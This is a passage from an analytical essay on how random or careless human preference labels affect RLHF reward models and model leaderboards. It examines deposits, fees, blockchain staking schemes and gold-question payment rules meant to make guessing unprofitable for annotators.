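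Accuracy and answer quality can also move in opposite directions without any added noise. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared two variants of DPO that use extra labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. One variant picked the preferred answer in 80.0% of test pairs and the other in 71.1%. But against a model trained with ordinary DPO, the more accurate variant won 57.8% of comparisons and the less accurate one won 62.4%. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of pairs each variant got right. The more accurate variant did better on pairs where the two answers were almost equally good, but worse on pairs with a clear winner.

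A developer therefore can't rule out harm from random feedback just because reward accuracy has barely changed. If 20% or 25% of the feedback is random, the harm is probably modest. At 40% it may be large, though that estimate is based on one model and one test of its answers.

### Rankings of nearly equal models

Votes on pairs of answers are also used to rank the models that wrote them, and far less noise can change these rankings. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 64 models, and replaced some with random votes. They followed three arbitrarily chosen models. With 1% of the votes random, one model dropped two places and the other two kept their ranks. With 10% random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. Making 10% of votes random flips at most about 5% of them, and flipping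 that many made almost no difference to accuracy in the training experiments.

The two models moved in opposite directions because the random votes happened to help one and hurt the other. Votes cast deliberately for one model move it further. Each model in this dataset appears in about 1,700 votes on average. For a middling model, replacing a tenth of those with coin tosses typically changes the win rate by about half a percentage point. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it is enough to move a model several places in the ranking if the models near it have very similar scores.

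Even if every visitor votes honestly, a win rate from 1,700 votes is uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the random votes added. Another sample of honest visitors could therefore also have changed the order of the models around 36th place. Chatbot Arena's full collection of two million votes was about 37 times as large as this dataset. With the same number of models, the typical change from 10% random votes would be about six times smaller.

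Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a dataset of 55,000, can change which model comes first. However, they searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, and someone voting at random is very unlikely to affect those. The result reflects how close the leading models were, and it doesn't mean that two careless voters would normally change the winner.

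Collecting more votes doesn't remove every error, because random votes shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose model A has a true score of 4 and model B a true score of 3.9. Visitors compare A only with a weak model that scores 0. They compare B only with a middling model that scores 1.95, which they also compare with the weak one. With 20% of the votes random, A's lead over the weak model shrinks from 4 to 2.05. B's lead over the weak model is made up of two gaps of 1.95, which shrink to 1.39 each and add up to 2.78. B therefore ranks well above A, and more votes in the same matchups would not correct the ranking. Real leaderboards compare most models with many others, which limits this effect. Chatbot Arena also favours matchups with uncertain results, which tend to be between models with similar scores.

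A reward model is less fragile than a leaderboard because small errors in its scores have small consequences. If it puts two almost equally good answers in the wrong order, the language model learns to write an answer that is almost as good. The reward model's overall quality also depends on thousands of pairs, many of which have a clear winner. On a leaderboard, people argue about the nearly tied models, and the model in first place gets the attention even if its lead is smaller than the noise.

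## When does random feedback earn more than it costs?

A guesser stays on a platform as long as the pay for accepted labels exceeds the cost of submitting every label, accepted or not. A short formula gives this condition and shows why charging everyone a fee doesn't help.

### The profit from one label

Suppose a platform checks each label in some way, for instance against the majority. If the label passes, the contributor receives the payment w and gets back any deposit. If it fails, the contributor receives nothing and loses the deposit d. In both cases the contributor has already spent the transaction cost f and an effort e, which is the smallest sum that would persuade them to read and compare the two answers. If a is the chance of acceptance, the average profit is

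profit = a × w − (1 − a) × d − f − e

For a guesser, e is about zero. When the platform compares labels with a verdict on which of two answers is better, a coin toss matches the verdict half the time, so a guesser's a is 0.5. Subtracting the guesser's profit from the honest contributor's shows that honest work pays better only if

(honest acceptance − random acceptance) × (w + d) > e

The transaction cost drops out, because both people pay it.

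In this example, an honest contributor's labels pass 75% of the time, the payment is 40 cents, the effort is worth 10 cents and the transaction cost is 5 cents. The table gives the average profit per label in cents, first for these numbers and then with one of them changed.

| Platform's rule | Honest contributor | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | +15 | +15 |
| No deposit, transaction cost raised to 21 cents | −1 | −1 |
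| 40-cent deposit | +5 | −5 |
| No deposit, payment raised to 80 cents | +45 | +35 |

Without a deposit, the guesser saves 10 cents of effort and loses 10 cents in rejected labels, so guessing and judging pay the same. Raising the fee until guessing is unprofitable also drives out the honest contributor. A deposit makes judging pay more than guessing, because the guesser loses it on half of all labels and the honest contributor loses it on only a quarter.

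Doubling the payment puts the honest contributor 10 cents ahead, as the deposit does, but the guesser now earns 35 cents a label. Platforms that can't ask workers for deposits often raise the payment through a bonus for good work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators on the recruitment site Prolific received a bonus only if they answered every gold question correctly. A bonus is part of w, so the platform provides the money instead of the contributor, and a lucky guesser still gains from it.

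### Speed, skimming and luck

Guessers can submit far more labels than honest contributors. If an honest contributor needs a minute per pair and a guesser five seconds, then under the first rule in the table the honest contributor takes home $15 an hour and the guesser $108. So unless the platform limits how many labels a person can submit, it has to make guessing lose money, not just pay less per label than honest work.

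Annotators can also make some effort, but not enough. Suppose someone skims both answers, which takes effort worth 3 cents, and passes 65% of the time. With the 40-cent deposit, skimming earns 4 cents a label and careful reading earns 5. The skimmer also works faster and probably earns more per hour. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models this choice for preference annotators, who pick a level of quality knowing that each additional point takes more effort than the last. A deposit large enough to deter coin-tossers may therefore still leave a platform with many skimmers.

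Luck partly hides the difference in earnings between honest newcomers and guessers. After ten labels with the 40-cent deposit, 22% of honest contributors have a net loss, counting their effort, while 38% of guessers have a net gain. After 100 labels, the figures are about 7% and 10%. An honest person who starts with a bad run may reasonably conclude that the platform is cheating them and leave.

### Accounts and reputations

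The cost of opening an account also counts towards f. If an account costs $5 and there is no deposit, a guesser who earns 15 cents a label recovers the $5 after 34 labels. On a blockchain the cost can be trivial. The registration that Sendros and colleagues measured would have cost about one cent at Ethereum's prices in late November 2026.

Unlike a fee per label, an account cost can separate guessers from honest people, provided that the platform closes guessers' accounts. The test with 20 repeated questions, for example, takes 400 labels. By then a guesser has earned $60, so the account would have to cost more than that. An honest contributor who stays for 10,000 labels would pay only 0.6 cents per label, but would have to find $60 before earning anything. (An attacker with many accounts raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

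A good reputation can replace part of the deposit. *AME* (2026), a framework for paying contributors to generative AI, counts a detected cheater's lost future income as part of the penalty, along with the money the system confiscates. In the example above, a deposit of 30 cents brings the guesser's profit to zero. If each rejection also reduced the contributor's later earnings by 20 cents, a deposit of 10 cents would be enough. This works less well on a guesser who plans to leave soon and so has little future income to lose.

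### How large should the deposit be?

With the payment at 40 cents, any deposit between 30 and 60 cents works. Below 30 cents the guesser makes money, and above 60 cents the honest contributor loses it. This range shrinks as honest people's labels fail more often, and eventually the platform has to raise the payment as well. For a guesser who passes half the time, the lowest payment that lets an honest contributor break even while the guesser earns nothing is

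w = f + e / (2a − 1)

where a is the honest contributor's acceptance. The deposit that goes with it is w − 2f.

| Honest acceptance | Lowest payment | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 cents | 15 cents |
| 62.5% | 45 cents | 35 cents |
| 60% | 55 cents | 45 cents |
| 55% | $1.05 | 95 cents |

If the platform instead compares each of the same contributor's labels with the label of one equally careful person, rather than with the majority label, the two people agree on only 62.5% of pairs, so the second row applies. This change nearly doubles the lowest payment.

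*OVIG* (2026) reaches the same result for companies that train AI models on a client's behalf. A suitable payment and deposit exist as long as the check catches cheats more often than it rejects honest work. If the difference between those two rates is narrow, deterring cheats can be expensive, as the last row of the table shows.

A platform that checks fewer labels needs a much larger deposit to deter guessing. If it checks one label in ten and accepts the rest, a guesser loses the deposit on only 5% of labels, so at a payment of 40 cents the break-even deposit rises from 30 cents to $6.60. The honest contributor's average profit is 7.5 cents a label in both cases, but a single rejection now loses them as much as they earn on average from 88 labels. Someone who submits 200 labels a day and waits a week for each deposit to be returned would have $9,240 tied up in deposits, compared with $420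 if the platform checked everything.

*Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) recognises this difficulty. In its formula, the deposit needed to make honest computing worthwhile rises as detection weakens, which raises the barrier for honest participants. The proof also assumes that nobody ever successfully challenges honest work, which is false for preference labels. If it were true, a large deposit would cost honest people nothing on average, so a designer could set it high.

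A platform can penalize people with good records less often. *TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing the reasoning of language models, pays human voters for correct votes and penalizes only some incorrect ones. The probability of a penalty falls as the voter's reputation rises, where reputation is a running average of how often the voter was right. Suppose this probability falls linearly from 50% for the worst record to 10% for a perfect one. A coin-tosser's reputation settles around one half, so 30% of their incorrect votes lead to a penalty, compared with 20% for someone who is right 75% of the time.

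With a payment of 40 cents and no fee, the penalty has to be $1.33 to bring the coin-tosser's expected earnings to zero. The honest voter then earns about 23 cents before accounting for effort, compared with 20 cents under an ordinary deposit. This improvement is small and comes only after the voter has built up a record.

### Deposit, refund and take

All these calculations assume that someone checks the labels. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, designed a scheme that uses the trained model itself as the check, so that no company has to review the work. The rules run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. It works as follows:

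1. The creator publishes a model that already classifies most examples correctly. Anyone can read its predictions for free.
2. A contributor submits an example and a label, such as a film review and the word "positive", together with a deposit. The contract stores the example and updates the model.
3. After a waiting period, the contributor can ask for a refund. The contract returns the whole deposit if the current model predicts the label that the contributor gave, and counts the contribution as verified.
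4. If the model predicts a different label, other contributors can take parts of the deposit. Only people with at least one verified contribution of their own may do this.
5. After a longer wait the creator can claim whatever is left, and eventually anyone can.

The waiting period gives others time to submit corrections, and Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week. They also propose a higher deposit when the last update was recent, which makes it expensive to flood the model with labels. Each person's share of a lost deposit is proportional to their verified contributions, so someone with 30 of 100 verified contributions can take 12 cents of a 40-cent deposit. This stops a contributor from recovering the whole deposit through a new account.

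Nobody is paid for a correct label, so w is zero. Someone who labels at random gets the deposit back about half the time, pays transaction costs every time, and can earn money only from other people's lost deposits.

The check has a serious weakness, which Harris and Waggoner acknowledge. Contributors can look up the model's prediction and submit the same label, hoping that the prediction doesn't change before the refund. This takes no judgement and is more likely to be accepted than honest work, especially when the model is wrong and an honest person would contradict it. The left side of the inequality is therefore negative, and a larger deposit only makes copying more attractive. The copier pays network fees but accumulates verified contributions, which bring a larger share of every deposit that others lose.

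Training a model on a label can also help that label pass the check for a refund. Harris and Waggoner warn that if a model reacts strongly to single examples, an attacker may get a refund before anyone corrects the label. This would be a bigger problem with large reward models that memorise single pairs, because once the model has memorised a random label, its prediction matches the label and the attacker gets a refund. To prevent this, the platform would have to check each label with a model that hadn't trained on it.

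### Harris's simulations

*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) simulated the scheme with two agents, one representing all honest contributors and the other representing all attackers.

| | Honest agent | Attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
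| Share of labels that are wrong | 0.01% | 100% |

The honest agent also monitored the model's accuracy on a test set. It always submitted when accuracy was at least 85%, and submitted less often when accuracy was lower. Both agents had to wait one day to get a refund or take a share of a lost deposit, and nine days to claim whatever was left.

Each run began with a model trained on 10% of the data, and the agents submitted the rest. Harris used three datasets: news articles to classify as reliable or fake, fitness-tracker records of people running or cycling, and positive or negative film reviews. He tried three simple kinds of model on each, and in all nine combinations the honest agent profited and the attacker lost money. With the film reviews, the attacker lost most or all of its balance.

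Accuracy mostly held up, except with the perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features, on the fitness data. Its accuracy fell sharply several times before recovering. Harris suggests this is because a perceptron changes only when its prediction differs from the submitted label, so each wrong label moved it, while correct labels that it already predicted didn't reinforce it. A platform that used this model to judge labels during one of those drops would have confiscated deposits from honest people and refunded attackers.

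These results are encouraging about deterring a clumsy saboteur, but they are much weaker evidence about guessers. Harris's attacker always submitted the wrong label. Someone who tossed a coin would submit the right one half the time, so they would lose money about half as fast and would also build up verified contributions, which entitle them to other people's deposits. Harris's attacker also never tried copying the model's predictions, which would have been the cheapest way to pass.

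The honest agent had an easy task too, because it gave the dataset's label 9,999 times out of 10,000. Harris and Waggoner designed the scheme for objectively correct labels, and they advise contributors to avoid ambiguous examples, which could lose them their deposits. Someone who judges which of two answers is better can't follow that advice, because close pairs are a normal part of the job.

### Who pays once the attackers leave?

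The honest agent's profit came from the attacker's lost deposits, so it would have ended if the attacker had left. The honest agent made about six submissions for each one of the attacker's, so a lost deposit of 100 units could bring in up to 17 units per honest submission.

The scheme only moves deposits from one contributor to another, and everyone pays network fees, so contributors as a group always lose money. With the earlier numbers, an honest label costs 15 cents in effort and fees. If every bad label loses a 40-cent deposit, honest contributors break even only if at least 27% of all labels are bad. Coin-tossers lose the deposit only half the time, so they would have to supply 43% of the labels. Both figures assume that honest contributors receive every lost deposit and lose none of their own to attackers, so the true shares would be higher.

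No sensible guesser would supply those labels, because guessers would not be paid. Only people willing to pay to damage the model would supply them, and honest labellers' income would come from those payments. Once the attackers give up, honest labellers have no financial reason to continue.

Harris and Waggoner don't intend contributors to make a living from the scheme. They want to create shared models that are free to use, and they compare the correction of bad labels to the correction of bad edits on Wikipedia. People who use the model every day may well label a few examples to improve it. A developer who needs 100,000 preference labels by next month has to bring in money from outside. (In another of their schemes, a sponsor provides a fund and pays contributors according to how much they improve the model.)

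### What the network charges

In September 2020 the network fees alone would have made most labelling pointless. For the news articles and the cheapest model, Harris put the fees at 39 cents to submit a label, 21 cents to claim a refund and 15 cents to take someone else's deposit, so an honest contributor spent 60 cents to submit one label and recover the deposit. *NF-Crowd* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2020) reports that fees at 2019 prices could make image tagging on one blockchain system cost over four times as much as on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Li and colleagues moved most of the steps off the blockchain, which cut the total cost of running a design contest to under $2, however many people took part.

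Fees have fallen sharply since then. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median price of 0.062 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas on November 26, 2026, with ether, Ethereum's currency, at $1,692. At those prices, Harris's gas figures come to 2.8 cents for a submission, 1.4 cents for a refund and 1.1 cents for taking a deposit. The total is about 5 cents, down from 75 cents in 2020. Networks built on top of Ethereum are cheaper still.

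Ethereum's transaction fees occasionally jump far above their average. *Ethereum bate récord de operaciones, pero sus ingresos por tarifas se desploman* (iProUP, 2026) reports that the median fee on the main network fell from 35 cents to 3.5 cents. But *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein* (BTC-ECHO, 2026) gives an average of 26 cents for the second quarter of 2026, and reports that total fees jumped to $6.58 million on October 29. With roughly two million transactions a day, that is about $3 each, which nobody would pay to recover a 40-cent deposit. Contributors can wait for fees to fall, but only until the date when others may claim the money.

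Deposits in a cryptocurrency can also lose value while the contributor waits. Ether lost 26% in November 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Wallet Count Hit New Record Even as ETH Tanked in November* (2026). A deposit worth 40 cents at the start of that month would have been worth about 30 cents at the end. Like a fee, this loss falls on both honest contributors and guessers. A deposit in a currency tied to the dollar would avoid most of it.

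Lower fees help honest contributors, but they also make guessing slightly more profitable. If f drops from 5 cents to zero, a guesser on a platform without deposits earns 20 cents a label instead of 15. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of public registries on three blockchains, where people and programs rate AI agents. More than 98% of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of the reviewers appeared to be part of a coordinated campaign, because their accounts were first funded from the same source as other reviewers' accounts.

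A shared source of money is only a hint that one person controls several accounts, since unrelated people may fund their accounts through the same exchange. The raters also probably wanted to promote certain agents rather than collect payments for labels. Still, these registries show that transaction fees alone don't keep worthless feedback out.

### Newer staking systems

Kader, Kang and Seneviratne's *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (2024) describes other ways to fund honest contributors. The system's creator puts in a starting sum, lost deposits add to it, and people who use the finished model pay a small fee. The fees can continue after attackers leave, but whether they would cover the payments depends on how many people use the model, which the paper doesn't estimate.

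Their payment rule is harsh on contributors. The system retrains the model with the new data and measures the change in accuracy. If accuracy rises, the contributor gets the deposit back plus the deposit multiplied by the relative improvement. If accuracy falls, the contributor loses the whole deposit. A contributor who deposits $10 and raises accuracy from 83% to 84% gains 12 cents. At that rate, the contributor would have to raise accuracy 98.8% of the time to break even, before fees and effort.

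Honest contributors' balances grew over 50 rounds in the simulation, but Kader and colleagues gave these contributors data selected to perform better than the starting set, and gave the attackers reversed labels. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary honest person could reach 98.8%.

*AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a staking system that ran with real participants from April to December 2024. Some participants trained models, and 1,051 others, called validators, scored them. Each day the system created 1,074 new tokens and divided them among the participants. A system can fund its payments this way, but the tokens are only worth something if people want to buy them.

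A validator's share rose with the size of their deposit and fell as their scores moved away from the average, which was weighted by deposit. This favours wealthy validators, who earn more for the same work and also pull the average towards their own scores. A validator who holds half of all the validators' deposits is only half as far from this average as from the average of the other validators.

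The rule pays a careless validator less but doesn't take the deposit, so d is zero and careless scoring costs little beyond fees and locked-up tokens. Earnings also varied widely, averaging 70 tokens per validator with a standard deviation of 159. The system ran on a test network, where tokens normally have no market price, so the results show that people will take part but not how they behave with their own money at risk.

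*MAGNET* (2026) describes a network in which reviewers, who also put down deposits, can challenge newly submitted training data. Unchallenged data passes automatically, and contributors of bad data lose money. With preference labels, this would resemble the spot checks described above. Unless reviewers compared the answers themselves, most random labels would pass, so contributors' deposits would have to be large to deter random feedback.

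Another paper titled *TRUST* (2026) proposes a marketplace for preference data and other annotations. It would score each annotation by agreement with others, performance on gold questions, consistency and expertise. It would pay annotators a fee per annotation and a bonus for accuracy. If annotators get the fee whatever their score, guessing becomes more attractive. Splitting the 40 cents from the example into a guaranteed 20 cents and a 20-cent bonus would raise the guesser's profit from 15 cents to 25.

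### The missing calculation for preference labels

Nobody appears to have published this profit calculation for preference labels with both network fees and lost deposits. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which models payment against effort, comes closest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews the wider work on incentives for human feedback, including contributors who misreport to influence the model and payments that encourage truthful answers when no correct answer is available. It also notes that how a developer collects feedback affects how much truthful feedback costs.

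Published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the payment needed to deter random feedback. If a platform checked labels with the small model that Cho and colleagues trained, an honest contributor would pass about 63% of the time, and one who answered at random would pass 50% of the time. If labeling honestly took 10 cents' worth of effort and the fee was 5 cents, the lowest workable payment would be about 43 cents, with a deposit of 33 cents, which isn't a prohibitive price for a label.

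However, the honest contributor would lose the deposit on more than a third of labels and only just break even, so the platform would have to pay more to keep contributors. The estimate also assumes that contributors don't know what the model predicts. If they can query it, as in Harris and Waggoner's scheme, a program can submit the model's predictions and pass nearly every time. A deposit therefore deters guessers only if the platform checks labels against verdicts that contributors can't look up.

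## Can questions with known answers make guessing unprofitable?

A platform can keep its verdicts secret by mixing in questions it has already answered. These gold questions look like the rest, so contributors can't tell which they are. The platform pays contributors based on their answers to the gold questions and keeps their other answers as data. Someone who answers every question by tossing a coin also guesses on the gold ones, but how much pay they lose depends on how the platform turns gold answers into pay.

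### Adding up correct answers

Under the simplest rule, workers earn a fixed sum for every correct gold answer. Suppose a batch has 50 comparisons, five of them gold, and each correct gold answer earns 64 cents, up to a maximum of $3.20. On average, a guesser gets half the gold questions right and earns $1.60. Adding gold questions doesn't lower this average if the maximum stays the same. With 20 gold questions at 16 cents each, the guesser still averages $1.60, and the income varies less from batch to batch.

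### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, multiply scores instead of adding them. Workers can answer a question or skip it by choosing "I'm not sure". The platform sets a confidence threshold T, such as 75%, and wants workers to answer when they are more confident than that and to skip when they are less confident. A correct gold answer scores 1/T, a skipped one scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0. With G gold questions, the worker receives

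payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (product of the G scores)

In their example, T is one half, there are three gold questions, and the payment ranges from zero to 80 cents. It starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct gold answer, but a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

The scores give workers a financial reason to skip questions when they are too unsure of the answer. If a worker believes that an answer is correct with probability p, giving it multiplies the expected payment by p/T, while skipping multiplies it by 1. Answering therefore pays more when p is above T, and skipping pays more when p is below T. Since any question could be gold, the same reasoning applies to all of them.

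A guesser who answers everything gets paid only if all G guesses on the gold questions are correct. On two-way questions, the expected payment is the maximum divided by 2^G. With five gold questions and a maximum of $3.20, that is 10 cents instead of $1.60. More options per question reduce the expected payment further (to 0.3 cents with four options), so two-way questions are the least favourable case for the platform.

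Guessing can be worthwhile even if it earns only 10 cents a batch. At the speeds assumed earlier, a guesser finishes a batch of 50 comparisons in about four minutes and makes $1.44 an hour. An honest worker who gets 75% of gold questions right averages 76 cents for 50 minutes of work, or 91 cents an hour. Raising the maximum payment increases both incomes in proportion. But a transaction cost of 10 cents per batch, or a deposit of about the same size, eliminates the guesser's profit and costs the honest worker only an eighth of the payment. If the platform instead pays by the total number of correct answers, the transaction cost would have to be $1.60 to eliminate the guesser's profit.

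### Why a gentler rule doesn't work

Double or nothing seems needlessly harsh, since one mistake cancels any number of correct answers. Shah and Zhou started from a much milder requirement, *no free lunch*, under which a worker who answers one or more gold questions, all incorrectly, must receive the minimum payment. A worker with one correct answer and four wrong ones could still earn more than the minimum.

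They prove that double or nothing is nevertheless the only rule that satisfies no free lunch and always makes it most profitable to answer above the threshold and skip below it. The proof takes the minimum payment as zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for every gold question, whatever happened on the others,

T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped

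Suppose a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips all the others. No free lunch sets the payment to zero. In the equation for any of the skipped questions, the right-hand side is the payment for skipping, so it is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left, for a correct answer and for a wrong one, must also be zero. Repeating the argument for the remaining questions shows that one wrong answer always reduces the whole payment to zero. With no wrong answers, by the equation, answering a question correctly pays 1/T times as much as skipping it, which gives the formula.

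Shah and Zhou also prove that, for a given maximum payment, every other rule that encourages workers to answer and skip in this way pays random answerers more.

The rule pays even people who skip everything. They receive the maximum times T^G, which is 76 cents in the example at a threshold of 75%, as much as the honest worker who is right 75% of the time. A guesser would therefore do better to skip the whole batch. That at least keeps random labels out of the data, and a platform can spot an empty batch and close the account.

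Shah and Zhou show that a payment rule must pay something for an empty batch to persuade workers who are unsure about every question to skip them all. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, a random answer couldn't earn less and might earn more.

### The test on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 worked under double or nothing, and 35 worked under a variant in which they also stated how confident they were, for a total of 945 completed tasks. Everyone also received a small fixed payment.

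Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered, and the total cost was about the same or lower. Some improvement was expected because people skipped the questions they found hard, so the researchers also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks. Double or nothing still reduced errors in most cases, often by half or more.

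Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary. The workers were paid under the rule only briefly and in small sums, so they had little time to learn how to exploit it. They also needed at least 100 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rate, which probably kept out many guessers. The results support the skip option for honest workers, but they don't show what happens when people set out to guess for money.

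### When answers are matters of taste

Every question in those tasks had one correct answer, as the theory assumes. With preference labels, the answer key is often only the majority's opinion, and a careful worker may disagree with it. The table shows how much money these disagreements cost a worker who answers every question in a batch that has five gold questions and pays at most $3.20.

| Chance of matching each gold answer | Average pay, adding up | Average pay, double or nothing | Chance of no pay, double or nothing |
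|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guesser) | $1.60 | $0.10 | 97% |
| 75% | $2.40 | $0.76 | 76% |
| 90% | $2.88 | $1.89 | 41% |
| 99% | $3.17 | $3.04 | 5% |

Two people who read equally carefully can be in the second and third rows because one has more conventional tastes, and that person earns two and a half times as much. Contributors therefore learn to predict the answer key, as they also would if their pay were docked for minority opinions.

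The platform can compensate for the lower average by raising the maximum payment to about $10. The 75% worker then averages $2.40 again, while a guesser still averages only 32 cents. But the honest worker now earns $10 on one batch in four and nothing on the other three. Shah and Zhou argue that workers needn't worry about this variation, because they complete tens or hundreds of short tasks a day and their wages soon settle near the average. That argument is less convincing for 50-minute batches, because someone who completes nine a day would earn nothing on about 9% of days.

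Skipping helps if people know which pairs are close. Suppose half the pairs have an obvious answer and half are toss-ups. A worker who answers everything is right 75% of the time and averages 76 cents. At a threshold of 75%, a worker who skips the toss-ups averages $1.64. The developer then loses the labels on close pairs, although a skip is a sign that a pair may be close.

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) offers a way to record such cases as ties by letting workers select several options. A worker who leaves out the correct option on any gold question is paid nothing, and the payment falls by a fixed percentage for every extra option selected. When there are only two answers, selecting both works like skipping, so a 25% reduction gives the same incentives as a threshold of 75%.

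### A bonus for passing a test

A platform can also pay a bonus to anyone who gets enough gold questions right, even if they miss some. Suppose it uses 30 gold questions and a pass mark of 20. A guesser passes about 5% of the time, an honest worker who matches 75% of the answers passes 89% of the time, and one who matches 90% almost always passes. If the bonus is $3.20, their average bonuses would be 16 cents, $2.86 and $3.20.

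These payments are much fairer to honest workers than double or nothing with five gold questions. They don't contradict the uniqueness proof, because a pass mark doesn't give workers the right incentive to skip questions when their confidence is below a fixed level. The pass-mark scheme needs six times as many gold questions, and a worker who could match 90% of the answers can make less effort, match only 75%, and still usually get the bonus.

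Shang Liu and colleagues analyse this problem in *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They use a principal-agent model, economists' standard model of an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then decides how much care to take, weighing the expected pay against the effort. In the simplest version, the annotator judges some share of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. The company estimates the annotator's care from only n checked labels and pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

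Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a good annotator failing by bad luck shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. It would shrink exponentially if annotators always took the same care, but a more precise test lets them save effort by safely moving closer to the pass mark. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the chance of failing by a factor of about 2.4. These failures cost the company money, because risk-averse annotators want higher pay in exchange for an uncertain bonus.

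*How Humans Help LLMs* finds that pay proportional to the average score handles this better. The company's loss, compared with what it could achieve if it observed care directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. However, proportional pay is equivalent to adding up correct answers, which gives a guesser half the maximum. The two results are compatible because the model fixes the number of labels per annotator. It shows how to motivate someone doing a set job, but not how to deter a guesser who finishes a dozen batches in the time an honest annotator takes for one. For an open crowd, a pass mark is probably safer, even if annotators ease off a little.

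### Choosing gold questions

Checking ordinary preference labels is slow because honest people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many labels a company would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who sometimes answers at random. Even the best possible test, given how many people prefer each answer, needs 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three public datasets, though far fewer on a fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner. The researchers remark that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the annotation instead.

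*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for gold questions. First, the answer should be highly certain. If every attentive person agrees with the answer key, an attentive annotator scores 100% and a guesser averages 50%. If only 75% agree, the attentive annotator averages 75%, and the company needs about four times as many questions to distinguish the two with the same precision. Second, gold questions should look like ordinary ones, because otherwise annotators can answer only the gold questions carefully and guess on the rest.

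To find suitable pairs, the researchers use an existing reward model to predict the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other, and take the pairs where that probability is closest to 0% or 100%. On most of the six datasets they tried, more than 90% of the predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the recorded preference.

That is still too uncertain for double-or-nothing payment. An honest worker who matches each gold answer 90% of the time loses the whole payment on 41% of batches with five gold questions, and on 96% of batches with 30. The researchers suggest having human experts remove doubtful candidates. They recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred.

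### An experiment with 90 annotators

The researchers tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model was most certain about. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that labeled each as an attention check and gave the answer to select. People in both groups could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both gold questions right.

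The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions did better on the rest of the work, so these questions provide some information about quality. It is less clear that they provide more than instructed questions do. Even if each group of 45 had split evenly between passing and failing, the difference between 11.1 and 7.0 points would be smaller than its standard error of about 5 points.

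*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also concludes that ordinary-looking questions influence behaviour more strongly. The experiment can't show this, because everyone was offered the same bonus. The results show only that gold questions help to sort annotators.

Most of the people who failed were probably not guessers, since they averaged 81% on the other pairs and guessers would average 50%. If the group that failed the ordinary-looking questions consisted only of guessers and people as accurate as those who passed, about a quarter of its members would be guessers, and withholding the bonus would punish about three honest people for each one.

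The payments would not have deterred guessing either. A guesser keeps the base payment and gets both gold questions right a quarter of the time, so on average they earn 75% of what a perfect annotator earns. To deter guessing, a platform would have to make more of the pay depend on gold questions and use more than two of them.

### Costs, leaks and easy cases

Every gold question replaces a comparison that would have produced new data. Gold questions made up 22% of the paid work in the Prolific experiment. A platform that wants 30 gold questions to make up no more than 10% has to judge contributors on batches of at least 300 comparisons. If each comparison takes a minute, an honest newcomer would work for at least five hours before learning whether they would be paid.

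Platforms save money by reusing gold questions, but reuse makes the questions easier to recognise. Many ordinary pairs go to only one contributor, so contributors who compare notes can suspect that any pair several of them have seen is a gold question. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites earlier work on annotators who collude this way and warns that having few gold questions encourages collusion.

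Leaks are especially damaging under double or nothing, since each known answer doubles a guesser's average pay. A guesser who knows three of the five answers averages 80 cents, more than the honest worker who is right 75% of the time. A platform can keep replacing its gold questions by choosing new ones automatically. But if it uses a public reward model to choose them, a contributor can run the same model to find the likely gold questions, and a language model may be able to answer them without any human judgement.

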